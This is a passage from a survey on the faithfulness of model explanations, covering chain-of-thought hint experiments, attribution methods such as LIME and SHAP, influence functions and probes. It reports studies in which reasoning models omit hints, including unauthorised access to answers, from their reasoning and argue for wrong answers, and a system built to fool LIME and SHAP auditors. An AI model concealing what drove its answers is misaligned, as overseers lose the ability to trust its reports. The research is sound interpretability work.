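The noise test added increasing amounts of random noise to T5's input embeddings. If the label changed while the explanation stayed sensible, or the reverse, the two probably came from separate processes. Instead, they failed together. With moderate noise, T5 still answered "have fun" to a question about a hamburger and gave a reasonable explanation. With slightly more, it no longer did either, and its explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". This is weak evidence of a shared process, because that much noise may have made the question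 unreadable even to two separate processes.

The other test was whether the label and the explanation depended on the same words. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the label, hid up to 30% of the words in each text, and retrained the network on the incomplete texts. This made the explanations worse than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also made the labels worse. This result is more informative, though an important word in a question would probably matter to any good explanation of the answer, even one written by a different model. The researchers described both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

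T5 writes its output from left to right, and in these experiments it wrote the answer before the explanation, so no word of the explanation could have affected the answer. "Both at once" is therefore a better description of how researchers trained the network than of how it generates output.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for cases in which ExplainThenPredict would contradict itself. Their procedure had three steps:

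1. Take an explanation the system has written and turn it into a contradictory statement, for instance by removing "not".
2. Use a network trained in the reverse direction to propose a new hypothesis that might lead the system to write that statement.
3. Give the system the original premise with the new hypothesis, and check whether it writes exactly the contradictory statement.

For a premise about a man snowboarding, the system justified one label with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found an estimated 443 distinct contradictions with realistic hypotheses, a success rate of about 4.5%. A manual search found none, so a user might rarely notice the problem.

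Two contradictory explanations can both be faithful. Camburu and colleagues observe that the system may really have relied on contradictory claims, in which case its explanations accurately describe bad reasoning. That seems more likely here, since this system's label depends only on its explanation. After writing that snowboarding is not done outside, it wrongly concluded that "The guy is outside" contradicted the premise.

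### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Current language models usually write a chain of thought before they answer. The order is the same as in ExplainThenPredict, but one network writes both the chain of thought and the answer, and it still has the question as input when it answers. The question can therefore influence the answer through the written steps or directly through the network's hidden states.

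Turpin and colleagues introduced a popular way of testing model-written explanations in 2023. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint. They don't need to know everything that influenced the model, because they added one influence themselves.

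*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied this test to two reasoning models, language models trained to write long chains of thought. The hints in the prompts included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

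Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer when the hint pointed to it. The models learned to choose that answer in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Their chains of thought often argued that the wrong answer was correct.

More recent models have higher disclosure rates on similar tests, although the rates vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares 12 models and finds that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it affected. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. DeepSeek R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in this test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's.

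Part of that difference probably comes from how the studies detect an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me*, a different detection method raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6% for the same models. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies, and a single disclosure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

It also matters which text a person can see, because reasoning models write "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 answers from 12 open-weight models that were affected by a hint. In 55.4% of cases, the thinking text acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. Only 11.8% acknowledged it in neither place. Someone who reads only the visible answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

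*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because better models will no longer make the mistakes the tests depend on. The thousands of affected answers in the 2026 studies suggest that this hasn't happened yet, at least for the models those studies cover. No leading developer reports results from a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, while Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety framework reports.

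### Causing the answer and reporting its causes

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The hint experiments strongly support the claim that it isn't sufficient. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes a further, structural reason for doubt. A transformer performs many computations in parallel, and a sequence of sentences may be unable to represent them all.

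In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any readable account of a large network has to leave things out. An explanation might omit the professor's opinion but accurately describe other considerations that influenced the answer.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. At least 80% of the affected answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Replacing that reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore influenced some answers even though it omitted the hint.

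A further experiment separated the hint's two routes to the answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning that the model writes without the hint, and c_h the reasoning that it writes with the hint. If p is the probability of the answer that the hint suggests, then:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the reasoning it produced. In an invented example, the suggested answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint or its reasoning, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.60 with only the reasoning. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.50, so most of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning.

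With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect for all three models on all three datasets, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor. When the answer was hidden in metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, and the reasoning was closer to a justification of an answer the model had already taken from the metadata.

These results show that the text can cause an answer without reporting what caused the text. A model might read the professor's opinion, write an argument for the same answer, and then follow that argument. The indirect effect would be large, but a reader would wrongly believe that the argument came from the question alone. Leaving out the professor's influence is as serious as a false statement for someone testing whether the model defers to authority.

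Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether more attempts would bring out the missing information. When Gemma 3 4B answered a question 16 times, the chance that at least one chain mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the two Llama models it remained below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference with the other hints. The Gemma result suggests that a single chain can be incomplete by chance, but most users read only one chain and don't know which omission to look for.

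Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the program for detecting mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

Other papers similarly separate the question of whether a text influences the answer from whether it reports the model's reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought necessary if altering it changes the answer, but notes that a necessary chain can still omit important information from the prompt. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that warns models against leaving out an important cause or stating something that isn't part of their real reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) says that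 a text may mean one thing to a reader and serve a different purpose in the model. It cites experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

Barez and colleagues seem right that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a complete account of the model's reasoning, but an omission doesn't seem to make the rest of the text irrelevant, as Zaman and Srivastava argue.

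### Tasks that require written steps

The best argument for reading a chain of thought applies to tasks that a model can't do without one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it produces the next token. In a long calculation, it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. If so, those results will appear in the text, although perhaps not in a form that a person would understand.

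An early experiment supports the view that the content of the text matters. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced the reasoning with a row of full stops, which allowed the model as much extra computation but gave it no useful words. The full stops did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone couldn't explain the benefit of writing out the steps.

Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require a chain of thought, and suggested that models might be unable to hide their reasoning on harder ones. Training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems made it disclose hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Disclosure also tended to be lower on harder questions. This doesn't rule out Anthropic's suggestion, because a hint that supplies the answer removes the need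 to work through even a very hard question.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined difficulty more directly. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. If the model then gave a wrong answer, they concluded that it had followed the error. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

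| Questions | Original accuracy | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had changed numbers in the mathematics problems and words in the others, so the type of error might have explained the difference. When they tried the opposite combinations, the model followed only 6.5% of errors in words on the easy mathematics problems, but 64.5% of errors in numbers on a harder arithmetic task. Difficulty mattered much more than the type of error. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 followed errors less often, and difficulty had a weaker effect.

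A model that avoids an error in its written steps may have ignored the faulty step, or read and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to separate these cases. Depending on its instructions, that model classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations that didn't follow the error as ignoring the step. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that models depend on their written steps in some hard tasks, but weaker evidence that they ignore those steps in easy ones.

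Difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the question. Jia and Mu tested small models, and a larger one may solve the same problems without writing anything down. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* cautions that some of a model's reasoning may remain unwritten even when the model needs its text. For example, a long calculation could contain every intermediate result and still not mention that a comment in the prompt determined which method the model used.

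### Explanations on request

Users can also ask a chatbot to explain an answer it has already given. This is a predict-then-explain arrangement, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. The explanation may still describe the model accurately, and researchers can check this against the model's later behaviour.

Suppose a model labels the comedy phrase "positive", and a user asks for a small change that would make the label "negative". The model might propose "the year's worst and most unpredictable comedy". The user can then submit this phrase in a new session, where the model has no access to its earlier explanation. If the model still labels it "positive", the explanation was wrong about the model's behaviour. The test doesn't require access to the weights or human opinions about what makes a good explanation.

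But a successful prediction can be uninformative. If the model replaces the whole phrase with "a terrible film", the label will almost certainly change, but the user will learn little about the original decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore examines whether the proposed changes are minimal as well as faithful. The subtitle of *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) refers to the "unreliability" of such explanations.

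Madsen and colleagues developed checks of this kind in 2024, and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* adapts one of them to free-text explanations. The model edits its explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question again with the edited explanation in its prompt. If it switches to that different answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. This seems a poor measure of faithfulness, because a model that always follows the explanation in its prompt would pass every time, even if its original explanation had nothing to do with its original answer.

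Chance also complicates these tests, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should account for this variation instead of relying on one run. Otherwise, a failed prediction may reflect only a random change in the answer.

The broadest evidence in favour of explanations on request comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tests whether they help someone else predict the model. It covers 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. Another language model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a similar patient whose description differs in one or two respects. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once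 with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, it achieves 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of the possible improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, this gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% depending on the model, so every model's explanations were useful but left most of the possible improvement unrealised. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

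To test whether the predictors had benefited only from reading a sensible discussion of the case, the researchers also gave them explanations from other models that had reached the same answer. These helped less, even when they came from stronger models. This is good evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks. It doesn't show that the explanations describe the computation behind the answer, since an accurate summary of a model's habits would also help to predict its answers.

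Despite the average gain, some explanations were seriously misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

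## What does "post-hoc" group together?

The term "post-hoc" covers a chatbot's explanation of an answer it has already given, a gradient, the linear model that LIME fits, and a list of the training examples behind a prediction. Søgaard objected that the term can mean either "after inference" or "after training", but choosing one meaning would not make the class much more uniform. Its methods measure different things, need different kinds of access to the model, and can give conflicting scores even when applied correctly.

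The table compares six of these methods. The last column shows roughly how much work each involves for the comedy phrase, counted as seven words.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs | Work for the comedy phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in a word's embedding | Gradients | One pass forward and one back |
| Integrated gradients | Effect of many tiny changes between a blank input and the phrase | Gradients and a choice of blank input | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
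| Erasure | Effect of removing one word and keeping the rest | Outputs | 8 runs of the model |
| LIME | A word's weight in a linear imitation of the model | Outputs | Up to 128 different copies of the phrase |
| SHAP | A word's average effect when it joins other words | Outputs and a stand-in for missing words | 128 runs for exact values |
| Influence functions | Estimated effect of removing a training example | Weights, gradients and training data | A gradient for every training example, plus second derivatives |

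### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient for a word is a list of rates of change, one for each number in the word's embedding. To get a single score, researchers often treat this list as a vector and take its length. Madsen and colleagues point out that a length can't be negative, so the score doesn't show whether "best" pushed the classifier towards "positive" or away from it. A variant called gradient × input keeps the sign by multiplying each rate of change by the corresponding number in the embedding and adding up the results.

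Both versions describe only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common part of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. Its gradient at x = 2 is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, a word that has already raised a classifier's output to its maximum may get a gradient score close to zero.

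Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline b, which for text might be an embedding of all zeros. For each input i:

score_i = (x_i − b_i) × (average gradient for x_i on the straight line from b to x)

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

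The drawback is that the result now depends on the baseline and on points between it and the input that don't correspond to any text. For example, there is usually no word halfway between the embedding of "best" and a row of zeros.

### Erasure, LIME and SHAP

Erasure is the simplest method that needs only outputs:

score_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here the change in output after a deletion is itself the explanation, though researchers also use deletion to test other explanations. This method can miss important words when they are redundant. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for a confident "positive", deleting only one of them doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

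LIME deletes several words at a time. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define it, the linear model g has to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the altered copies z, with a limit on how many words may have a non-zero weight. The factor π(z) shrinks as a copy gets further from the original, so the linear model fits close copies better than distant ones.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction revealed a problem by giving high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data confirmed the problem, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

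Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players here are words. Start with a blank input, add the words one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value of word i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

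φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other words, and n is the number of words. The factor with factorials is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The comedy phrase has 128 sets of words, but a 30-word sentence has more than a billion. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at 20 to 25 inputs.

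For longer texts, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if the copies have the right weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, weights copies very differently from LIME. For a seven-word phrase, a copy with one word left gets a weight of 1/7, the same as a copy with one word missing, while a copy with three words left gets 1/70. LIME would give the one-word copy the lowest weight of the three.

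SHAP also requires a decision about how to replace missing words. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using replacements that are likely given the remaining words, but their experiments and most software take replacements from other texts regardless of which words remain. Suppose a classifier responds only to "Angeles", and "Los" never appears in its data without "Angeles". Most software gives "Los" a score of zero. Under the original definition, "Los" makes "Angeles" almost certain, so the two words share the credit about equally, even though the classifier ignores "Los".

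### One function and three answers

These methods can disagree even on a function with two inputs. Let f = max(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 0.9) and baseline (0, 0). The two inputs could be the strength of the praise in two sentences of a review, where the model outputs only the larger value, in this case 1.

| Method | Calculation for x₁ | Calculation for x₂ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The output rises exactly as fast as x₁ | A tiny change in x₂ has no effect | (1, 0) |
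| Erasure | 1 − 0.9 | 1 − 1 | (0.1, 0) |
| Shapley values | Average of 1 (x₁ arrives first) and 0.1 (x₁ arrives second) | Average of 0.9 (x₂ arrives first) and 0 (x₂ arrives second) | (0.55, 0.45) |

All three methods are local and post-hoc, and all three calculations are correct. The gradient measures the effect of slightly changing the praise in one sentence. Erasure measures the effect of removing the sentence altogether, which is small for x₁ because x₂ is almost as large. Shapley values also count the effect each sentence would have alone, so x₂ gets nearly half the credit even though removing it would not change the output. Someone would need the gradient to plan a small edit, and the erasure score to find out whether the verdict would stay the same without the first sentence.

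Integrated gradients gives (1, 0) because x₁ is larger than x₂ everywhere on the line after the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar conflict for the minimum of two numbers and call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

Shapley values and integrated gradients each have a mathematical proof in their favour, so proofs don't settle the choice between them. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties, including that the scores add up to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods based on a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs equally. The two proofs concern different classes of method and different lists of desirable properties.

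Ancona and colleagues favour Shapley values partly because nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical scores. In the example, when x₂ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, integrated gradients moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂, while the Shapley values hardly change. But the model itself switches from one input to the other at that point, so the jump isn't obviously a fault.

LIME's scores depend on how it weights the copies it fits. Here it fits a linear model to four copies: both inputs present, only x₁, only x₂, and neither. If all four count equally and the model includes a constant, the scores are (0.55, 0.45), the same as the Shapley values. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, they are (0.4, 0.3). As the weight of the empty copy approaches zero, the scores approach the erasure scores, (0.1, 0).

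The disagreement comes from the shape of the function. Ancona and colleagues show that for a linear model with a baseline of zero, erasure, gradient × input and integrated gradients all give exact Shapley values. For 2x₁ + x₂ at the same input, each would give (2, 0.9). When inputs interact, the methods can give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many of these conflicts to choices that researchers often leave unstated, including the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the altered copies and what counts as a missing input. It recommends reporting these choices with the scores.

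### Disagreement on real text

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had encountered disagreements between methods. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, so they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

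Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to a recurrent network that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared each method's top 11 words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in the same position on both lists. This measure is very strict, since the lists "best, unpredictable, comedy" and "unpredictable, comedy, best" would score zero. But even when words were counted if they appeared on both lists in any position, gradients and gradient × input, which agreed comparatively well, shared only 61% of their top words.

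Transformers seem to make the problem worse. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared methods on five datasets, using a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Agreement was substantially lower for DistilBERT. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods rank all the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The results for DistilBERT included:

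| Pair of methods | Range of τ across the five datasets |
|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 |

A τ of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The last two pairs of methods agree better because Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, but even these related methods often differ. The figures probably overstate the practical problem somewhat, because they cover every word in the text, including words like "the" and "of", whose relative order matters little.

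It is also hard to predict which methods will agree. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient-based methods agreed better with each other than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found instead that LIME and a version of SHAP agreed best, and that every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient × input was among those that agreed least. For systems that summarise news articles, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found rank correlations ranging from 0.17, between LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP, to 0.44, between that version of SHAP and attention.

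Some disagreement in practice comes from error, unlike in the example with two inputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually work from a random sample of copies, so their scores can vary from run to run. Kancharla noticed this with SHAP on a film-review classifier, and also found that the scores changed when he altered the background data, though he gives no figures. A user who sees two conflicting heat maps can't tell how much of the difference is noise and how much comes from the methods measuring different things.

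Practitioners have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of them, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should at least stop treating agreement with an established method as evidence that an explanation is good, as Jain and Wallace did when they tested attention. That seems right, because the established methods don't agree with each other either. Neely and colleagues' alternative is to ask people whether an explanation matches their intuition. This is less convincing, because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

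The same methods are now used on large language models, which requires first choosing which output to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) holds the response fixed and scores each token of the prompt. It compares its methods with LIME, erasure and gradient-based scores on six models, but uses only seven prompts.

### What access to the model settles

Someone who sees only a classifier's outputs can run erasure, LIME or Kernel SHAP, but can't compute a gradient. Methods that need more access to the model aren't necessarily more faithful.

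There is some basis for this, because the surrogates that LIME and Kernel SHAP fit may not work like the model. In the example of the maximum, the model picks the larger input, while Kernel SHAP's linear surrogate adds 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂. The surrogate gives the correct output of 1 when both inputs are present. When only x₁ is present, it gives 0.55, but the model still outputs 1.

An explanation method that imitates a model from the outside is also easier to deceive. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-part system that applies a biased rule to real records and an unbiased one to the artificially altered records that LIME and SHAP rely on. In one case it classified real defendants as high-risk purely by race, yet standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race as important. LIME may well have described the unbiased component accurately,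 but that component never decides a real case. The study used tables of personal data, but Hsia and colleagues' wrapper for film reviews, which recognises incomplete texts, shows that similar tricks work on language.

This deception doesn't affect gradients, which are computed from the network itself and so avoid the risk of a bad imitation. But a gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. In the flat part of Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the gradient is zero, so it gives no credit to the only input and doesn't explain why the output is 1.

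Gradients also reveal less about a model's internals than their place on the access axis suggests. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks that always give the same outputs have the same gradients, however different their workings. For example, one network could compute the maximum of x₁ and x₂ as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and another as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The gradient at (1, 0.9) is (1, 0) for both. They consider this property, called implementation invariance, a virtue because an explanation shouldn't depend on unimportant details of the implementation. But it is a limitation for anyone who wants to know how a model produced an output, which is why Lyu and colleagues rejected implementation invariance as a requirement.

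In principle, someone without access to the weights could estimate the gradient of such a function by changing each input very slightly and measuring how the output changes. Access to the network makes the calculation fast and exact, and for text it is usually the only practical way to make changes smaller than a whole word. So a white-box method can still produce an explanation that describes only how outputs depend on inputs.

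### Explaining a prediction by its training data

Influence functions need more access than any of these methods, but they are closely related to erasure. Erasure removes a word from the input, while influence functions estimate what would happen after removing an example from the training data. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model without that example, which is far too expensive to repeat for each one. Influence functions replace the retraining with a formula:

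change in loss on x ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here x is the text whose prediction needs explaining, z is a training example, n is the number of training examples, and L is the loss. The formula has three parts:

1. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which shows how that example pulls on the model's weights.
2. H⁻¹ converts the pull into an estimate of how the weights would shift without the example. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the loss.
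3. ∇L(x) converts the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on x.

To see how the estimate works, suppose a program predicts the same rating for every film, the average of ten training ratings. The average is 5, and one of the ratings is a 9. The formula estimates that removing the 9 would change the prediction by (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, to 4.6. The true average of the other nine is about 4.56.

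H is much harder to work with for neural networks. For a model with 100 million weights, it has 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers approximate its effect without writing it out. The theory also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl, which isn't true of neural networks. Madsen and colleagues explain that researchers handle this by adding a constant to the diagonal of H until the calculation works. They also say the method is sometimes numerically unstable, because training drives the gradients it uses towards zero.

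Even so, the scores carry some information. Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that influence functions ranked highest and retrained BERT. It performed significantly worse than after removing the lowest-ranked 10% or a random 10%. This supports the ranking as a whole, but a user normally sees only a handful of examples for one prediction, and the experiment can't show that those examples mattered. Another common test checks whether the scores help find mislabelled training examples. Madsen and colleagues object that this test measures an example's influence on itself, which is rarely what users want to know. They also say that, in general, researchers have done very little to validate these methods on language.

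Like erasure, influence functions handle redundancy poorly. Suppose the training data contains ten nearly identical rave reviews of a comedy. Removing any one of them would hardly change the model, so each gets a low score, even if the ten together are the main reason for the 0.91.

Sun and colleagues describe a faster version by Guo and colleagues. It is about 80 times as fast, partly because it considers only the training examples most similar to the input, so it can miss an influential example that looks quite different.

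Turn-over dropout, another way to estimate a training example's influence, assigns each example a part of the network that the example never updates. After training, researchers compare that part's loss on the example with the loss of the part that did learn from it. Sun and colleagues class influence functions as post-hoc, but developers have to build turn-over dropout into training, so they can't apply it to a model trained without it.

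Researchers have called training-data attribution both "local" and "global", and each label fits one part of the formula. ∇L(x) concerns a single prediction, while H depends on the whole training set, so the score of one example depends on all the others. It would be clearer to say that these methods explain one prediction in terms of the model's training.

"Influential" also has two meanings. Influence functions are meant to measure an effect of training, whereas the classifier in *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) retrieves phrases from its training data whose vectors are similar to the input's. For an input that mentions "the good soup", it might retrieve "great food" and "excellent taste". It doesn't estimate what would happen without these phrases, and it computes its label separately from them. A phrase can resemble the input without having had much effect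 on the prediction.

Kancharla says training-data attribution is still used less in practice than word scores, but considers it increasingly relevant for checking data quality. Madsen and colleagues expected interest to grow with large language models, since people want to know what caused a model to write a particular passage. A full answer would identify which part of a training text mattered. Influence functions can do this with extra computation, but TracIn can't. Training-data attribution requires the training texts as well as white-box access to the model, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can't calculate the influence of its training texts unless the developer has published them.

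## Are probes and circuit analyses local, global or neither?

Most probes and circuit analyses are partly local and partly global. Researchers learn something from a large collection of texts, such as a direction in a model's hidden states, and then apply it to a single text. A more serious problem for probes than scope is that the model may not use all the information in its hidden states.

### How a probe works

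Suppose someone wants to know whether the film-review classifier's hidden states encode parts of speech. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on thousands of sentences in which people have marked each word's part of speech, and save the hidden state at every word. The classifier's own weights stay fixed.
2. Train a small second classifier, the probe, to predict the part of speech from the hidden state alone.
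3. Measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

The simplest probe is linear:

probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the hidden state, A and b are numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the possible tags.

The probe's tag for the word "unpredictable" is local and its overall accuracy is global, so both of the surveys' labels for probes have some basis. But neither result is about the classifier's output of 0.91 for the comedy phrase.

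### Does a probe find the property or learn it?

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. Hidden states usually retain the word's identity, so a probe could memorise that "comedy" is a noun. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

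They tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the largest one can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

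Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model as a whole. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. This accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising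 Probes for African Languages* (2025), and they remain useful for warning against large probes.

### Properties that a model encodes but doesn't need

Even a highly selective probe can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by making a property useless to models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model choose between the labels.

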